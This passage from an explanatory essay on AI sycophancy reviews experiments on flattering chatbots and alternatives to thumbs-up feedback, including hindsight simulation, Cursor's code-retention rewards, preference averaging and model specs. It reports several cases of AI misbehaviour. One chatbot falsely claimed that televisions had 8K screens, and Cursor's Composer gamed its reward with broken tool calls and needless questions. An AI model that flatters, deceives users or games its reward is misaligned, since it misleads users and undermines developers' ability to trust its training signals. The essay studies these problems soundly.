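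Opus counted the orders as encouraging disempowerment. But telling a hungry person to have lunch when they ask seems to do little harm, and most people would probably be glad of it the next day. The researchers concede that Opus was a noisy judge and sometimes classified two answers with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase like "you know best". They also say the higher ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer. Some of the flagged answers would therefore pass the test of reflective endorsement, although one that confirmed a delusion would not.

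### Flattering advice about a quarrel

Experiments can show how the same people would have reacted to different advice, which logged conversations can't. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026, reports three such experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States.

In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to affirm what the user had done about as often as commercial chatbots do, and another to disapprove.

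The table shows how much the flattering version changed people's answers, in points on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for more | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

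People therefore preferred the advice that made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. They also trusted it more. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received flattery. The effects were smaller for real quarrels, perhaps because people already had firm views about them.

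Cheng and colleagues tested two possible protections, and neither worked. Making the reply sound machine-like instead of warm didn't reduce its influence on how people saw the quarrel. People rated the reply lower when told an AI had written it than when they thought a person had, but it swayed them just as much. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". This resembles the false beliefs in the Claude data, since someone who mistakes flattery for an impartial opinion has no reason to discount it or rate it lower.

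The main weakness is that the comparison was between flattery and disapproval, with no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. Criticism may have made people more willing to apologise, rather than flattery making them less willing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this reading. It includes an additional study of 1,099 people that compared a flattering chatbot with a carefully neutral one. After a single conversation about a conflict, flattery didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

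They didn't measure willingness to apologise, so the two studies don't directly conflict. The distinction also matters less for a company that trains on votes. If users mark down criticism and the next model gives less of it, they lose whatever benefit they got from it.

It's also unclear how many people in the real quarrels should have apologised, because nobody judged who was at fault. The imagined quarrels are better evidence that flattery misled people, because outsiders had already judged those cases, though the outsiders were Reddit users with their own norms.

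### Three weeks of flattery

The main experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that people take more than three weeks to tire of flattery, if they tire of it at all. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

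Throughout the three weeks, people who used the flattering version found it more helpful and felt better afterward than people who used the neutral one. They also felt more understood, and this feeling grew over time even though the chatbot remembered nothing between conversations. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family.

They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they didn't spend less time with others. The difference is small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory, so the result needs replicating. If it is real, votes would be a poor way to detect it, because a user who leaves the chatbot pleased and then finds a friend a little disappointing has no reason to go back and click thumbs-down.

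The researchers also gave 500 people a direct comparison, which Claude's raters lacked. Each person talked briefly to all three unlabeled versions and chose one to continue with. The flattering version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

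A majority still wanted the flattering version after trying the alternatives, and not because they mistook it for a better adviser. Their preference was somewhat more considered than a thumbs-up, and a person could, on reflection, endorse wanting to feel understood. But they chose after only three exchanges with each version, and without knowing about any effect on their friendships. The neutral version may also have been unusually flat, because the researchers used a second pass through the model to remove anything validating.

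### Does more flattery win more approval?

Votes might keep pushing a model towards more agreement, or they might stop doing so once it is agreeable enough. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. One had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, one to agree gently, and one to agree even when the user was wrong. The fourth had no special instructions.

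When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accurate version still ended up right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version, 45% for the gently agreeable one and 9% for the very agreeable one. The researchers then had 200 people each discuss policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. People rated the accurate version lower than the ordinary one on five-point scales, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust.

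The two agreeable versions did no better than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary version was already quite sycophantic. It sided with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on standard tests. If this result holds more widely, votes would penalise a model that often disagrees with people but give developers little reason to make an agreeable model even more agreeable. But with only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a difference of a tenth of a point, which a company with millions of votes could detect and reward.

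Naveed and Fain also can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or how the accurate version expressed it. That version was told to be respectful, but people still found it less respectful. If its tone was the problem, a developer could change the tone and win back much of the approval without losing accuracy. If people wanted to hear that they were right, a better tone would help less, and training on their votes would continue to reduce accuracy.

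## Signals meant to capture considered judgement

A developer who doesn't want a model's accuracy to depend on what users enjoy hearing can collect a different signal. Companies and researchers have tried asking people more careful questions, asking them after the consequences are known, and checking whether they kept what the model made. They have also tried recording how raters disagree, and training on written guidelines for how a model should behave as well as on votes.

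### Asking users directly

Social media companies have the most experience with these signals. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with 18 participants, mostly from seven large platforms. Five of the seven already used surveys about individual posts. A platform shows a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" with a small random sample of posts, trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and adds the prediction to each post's ranking score. Random sampling stops the users who click most from dominating the data, although people can still ignore the question.

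The models predict survey answers weakly. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the model explained about 4% of the variation. Even so, several platforms found that at least one of their survey models was linked to better long-term retention, though some of their other surveys weren't. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence of this link.

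There is better public evidence for quality ratings, which are scores for a post or video that don't depend on who is looking at it. Some come from paid raters and others from classifiers. When YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month those users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

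Platforms usually test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. Tests of that length would probably have favoured the worse ranking in both cases. Even the longer tests measured only activity, so they don't show that users were glad of the time they spent.

Survey answers are closer to a considered judgement, but they depend heavily on how the question is worded. Workshop participants had often found that answers differed greatly between asking whether a post made the user angry and asking whether it would make people angry. Users also rarely choose anything except a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube dealt with this by offering one negative option and four positive ones, which ran from "good" to "absolutely outstanding".

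A company can also choose a survey question to get the answer it wants. Cunningham and colleagues write that platforms can try wordings until they find an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey is poor evidence that users asked for the resulting change, even if the change was a good one.

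Broad questions avoid some of this, but the answers barely change when the product does. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after changing its ranking in 2018 and found no difference in well-being between people who had the change and a group that had spent six months without it. A chatbot company that asked users once a month how satisfied they were would probably have the same difficulty, unless it compared very large groups or very different models.

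### Asking after the consequences

A rater who has just read an answer can only guess how the advice will turn out, and the answer itself influences the guess. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing raters the consequences before they judge the answer. A language model simulates the consequences, since real ones may take months and can hurt people.

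Let $y$ be the chatbot's answer, $a$ what the user does after reading it, and $s$ the facts that determine how well this works out, such as whether a television really has an 8K screen. In simplified form, ordinary feedback and hindsight feedback measure

$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid y)}\big[U(s,a)\big], \qquad V_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[U(s,a)\big]$$

where $U$ is the benefit to the user, $b$ is what the user believes after reading the answer, and $P$ is the simulator's estimate of the facts, made without seeing the answer. A chatbot can raise the first value by lying about the screen. The lie doesn't change $P$, so it can affect the second value only by changing what the user buys. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even when the simulator is wrong, because the chatbot's answer can't influence its mistakes. The mistakes still affect training,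 though. A simulator that expects most business plans to succeed would reward encouragement.

The researchers trained small Llama models to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. In each shopping task, the chatbot could see the features of three products, while the user knew only what they needed. Llama-3.1-70B played the user and the rater and simulated the outcomes. A purchase that lacked the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when the cheapest suitable product was $800 scored 0.8.

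When the simulated user rated the chatbot right after the conversation, training raised satisfaction, but the true score fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K screens when neither did. Training with hindsight feedback raised both satisfaction and the true score.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the help of one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement and could return it, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

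| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that compared these chatbots by thumbs-up ratings alone would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one. This is unusually direct evidence that people can approve of a conversation in the moment and judge the same conversation differently later.

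The shopping task suits the method well because every product either has the feature or doesn't. However, participants spent no real money and chose from set questions with prepared answers. People who bought nothing learned nothing new, so someone whom the chatbot had talked out of a good purchase had no reason to lower their rating. This lack of information would also matter for advice about jobs or relationships, where people seldom find out how a different choice would have turned out.

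The method also needs a simulator that predicts outcomes more accurately than the user. If a Claude user wrongly believes that colleagues are spying on them, a simulator that treated this belief as true would predict that confronting the colleagues would go well. On a standard sycophancy test, hindsight training in the shopping task lowered the rate from 68.5% to 66.7%, while training on immediate feedback raised it to 70.0%. The difference is small, though in both cases the training covered only selling products.

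### Learning from the code people keep

After programmers accept code from an AI, the project later shows whether they kept or removed it. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has trained on two versions of this signal.

The first comes from Tab, a feature that suggests the programmer's next edit, which they accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that it handles more than 400 million requests a day. ZenML's *LLMOps database* summarises how Cursor trained it to stay silent unless the chance of acceptance exceeded a target. One way to do this is to give 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average

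$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does better to make no suggestion when $p$ is below 25%. The new model showed 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate rose by 28%. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer interruptions.

Pressing Tab is still a quick decision. The labels also need a time limit. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source imitation, a suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer hasn't accepted it within ten seconds. A suggestion that a programmer reads carefully for eleven seconds therefore gets the same label as one the programmer disliked.

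Cursor's larger model, Composer, edits whole files on request, and Cursor tracks whether those edits stay in the code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor converts users' reactions into rewards, uses them to update the model, tests it, and can release a new version every five hours. In A/B tests, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Cursor doesn't give error ranges for these figures or say how long an edit had to last to count as kept.

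It does describe two cases of reward hacking. In one, Cursor threw away training examples in which Composer had incorrectly called a tool, such as those it uses to read files and run commands. Those failures never counted against Composer, so it learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples.

The other case was harder to notice. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a bad score by asking a question instead of editing. As an invented example, suppose an edit earns 1 point if the user keeps it and loses 1 if the user removes it, while a question earns nothing. An edit with a 30% chance of success then earns −0.4 on average, so asking scores better. Asking is sensible when the request is unclear, but the same reward also favours needless questions when the request is clear and the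 work is hard. Composer edited less and less until Cursor, which was monitoring the editing rate, changed the reward.

Meta's reward for hearts roughly halved the number of follow-up questions its assistant asked, and Cursor's reward for kept edits made Composer ask too many. Neither reward measured whether a question was useful.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get work done, and that each attempt serves as a bug report. This is partly right, but both hacks exploited the way Cursor turned users' behaviour into rewards. They raised the reward while making Composer less useful, and someone at Cursor still had to notice them.

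Kept code is better evidence than a thumbs-up because the programmer has usually run it. But Cursor gets most of its feedback within an hour, and a security hole can stay in a project for years because nobody has noticed it. The signal also works poorly for personal advice, where the closest equivalent to keeping code is acting on the advice. A Claude user can do that while holding a false belief, for example by confronting a supposed conspirator.

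### What averaging does to disagreement

All these methods still combine many people's judgements into one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues, in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), worked out what that score means when raters differ in ways the data don't record, such as income or politics. They proved that ordinary preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. With $n$ possible answers and every pair compared equally often, an answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning:

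$$B(x) = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{z \neq x} P(x \text{ beats } z)$$

Suppose students ask a chatbot how to pay for college. Answer A covers loans and savings, C covers grants for low-income students, and B covers all three. Of 100 raters, 60 come from better-off families and prefer A to B and B to C. The other 40 have low incomes and prefer B to C and C to A. The table shows how many raters choose each row's answer over each column's.

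| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 40 | – | 100 | 70 |
| C | 40 | 0 | – | 20 |

A reward model trained on these comparisons gives B the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. That seems reasonable here, since B is nobody's last choice. But if the developer never generates C, only the comparison between A and B is left, and A scores higher. The highest-scoring answer therefore depends on which other answers raters saw, even if nobody changes their mind about A or B.

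The outcome is worse for a small minority. If only 10 of the 100 raters have low incomes, A's average is 90 and B's is 55. Better-off students might lose only a few seconds by reading about grants, while the others could miss out on thousands of dollars. But a comparison records only which answer a rater preferred, not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a similar example, in which preference learning gives too little weight to low-income students who care a great deal about Pell Grants, a form of US federal aid.

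Their remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Answer A would then have a wide range, showing the developer that it suits some people well and others badly. The developer could then choose knowingly between the answer with the highest average score and the one whose lowest score is highest.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) repeats the Borda result but cites a limit to the comparison with elections. Voters choose from a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model has a practically unlimited number of possible answers. The model also changes as developers collect more votes. In the college example, a model trained towards A would produce fewer B's for the next group of raters to choose.

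Meta's Community Alignment dataset gives raters a wider range of answers to choose from. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the 2025 paper that introduced it, reports a study of 15,000 people in five countries, whose preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models did. If all the answers on offer reflect similar values, raters can't show that they wanted something else, and recruiting more raters doesn't help. The researchers therefore prompted a model to write sets of deliberately varied answers, and collected almost 200,000 comparisons.

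That may be one reason why Bhattacharjee and colleagues found almost no overall preference for agreement in this dataset, although its raters and instructions also differed from Chatbot Arena's. The dataset makes disagreement easier to learn but doesn't settle what to do about it. Its creators don't recommend that models adapt to every preference, and they call representing different preferences an intermediate step. A developer could use the data to personalise a chatbot, as Midjourney does with pictures, but a model can also use a person's profile to flatter them.

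### Principles in writing

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long descriptions of how their models should behave. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid flattery, and not to encourage people to use it heavily or depend on it against their genuine interests. Depending on Claude is fine if the person would endorse it on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming.

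OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Model Spec in October 2026, built around five values. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. One of the values, human agency, is relevant to reliance. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". The model should consider how the user might respond if given relevant information, shown overlooked consequences or given a chance to think.

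Both companies have therefore adopted something close to reflective endorsement as a goal. To train towards it, a developer can have a language model compare answers using the written principles, then train a reward model on its choices. Anthropic introduced this method in 2022 as Constitutional AI. The judging model doesn't enjoy praise for a business plan as the plan's author would, but it may have learned to favour agreeable writing from its own training.

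Principles outweigh votes only if they are given enough weight in the score. In the business-plan example, the agreeable answer led by 0.79 points when the vote reward had full weight. A half-point penalty for flattery would leave it ahead, but a one-point penalty would put the candid answer first.

OpenAI already had a Model Spec when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. In its first post about the update, OpenAI explained that it taught models to apply the Spec's principles partly with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings therefore helped determine what the principles meant in practice, although ideally the principles would limit the ratings' influence.

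The models' behaviour also falls short of the written goals. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. It reported finding sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the tests OpenAI has published for how well its models follow the Spec. When OpenAI released the October version of the Spec, it conceded that its models didn't yet fully reflect it.

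Vague principles are also a problem. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so they teach a model little about hard cases. Flattery is often a hard case, because a warm sentence that comforts one person can mislead another.

### Who decides what counts as considered

Each of these methods requires somebody to choose the survey question, the simulated consequences, the raters or the principles. If a user gives flattery a thumbs-up and the company trains against it, the company has put its own view of what the user would want on reflection above what the user said. Critics can fairly call that paternalism. The risk is greatest where people disagree about what is good for them, as with an adult who enjoys a romantic chatbot and sees nothing wrong with it.

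One reply is that training on votes isn't neutral either. The company decides where to put the thumb button, which clicks to record and how much they count, and people who never vote have no say. Defaults alone can have a very large effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite internal Meta figures from a court case, in which 0.72% of people hid the number of likes when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left likes hidden when that was the default. It would be hard to tell from those two numbers what users really want. Companies therefore can't avoid making these choices, though that doesn't show they make them well.

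OpenAI responds by separating helping someone reflect from deciding for them. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it should not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a related reason for leaving most choices to users: the company would otherwise be judging morality on a very broad scale.

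This works well in a conversation, where the user can read the warning and send the email anyway, but less well in training, because the company sets the model's default before the user arrives. Someone who has only received gentle answers can't easily object to the missing criticism. Letting users choose a blunter style helps, but the workshop's participants reported that on most platforms only a few percent of people use such controls.

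Asking the same person again is probably the least paternalistic option. In the shopping study, participants judged the chatbot by whether a product met the requirement they had been given, and nobody told them how satisfied they ought to be. A company could similarly ask a random sample of users, a month after they received real advice, whether they were glad of it. Users might sincerely approve of advice that left them with a false belief, so where that may have happened, the company would need other evidence as well. It would then be relying again on its own view of what is true, which is easier to defend for a product's features or a medical fact than for a quarrel between partners.

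The Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* raises a different objection, to the comparison between Claude and an experienced professional. People trust professionals' discretion partly because professionals are licensed and can be sued or dismissed. None of this applies to Claude. The companies can be held accountable to some extent, as the lawsuits over GPT-4o show, but a court can only act after the harm, and it will have trouble judging a training decision that the company keeps secret. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, note that little independent guidance exists on writing model specs, and offer some. Publishing the principles at least lets outsiders dispute them, which they can't do with the undisclosed weight given to thumbs-up ratings in training.
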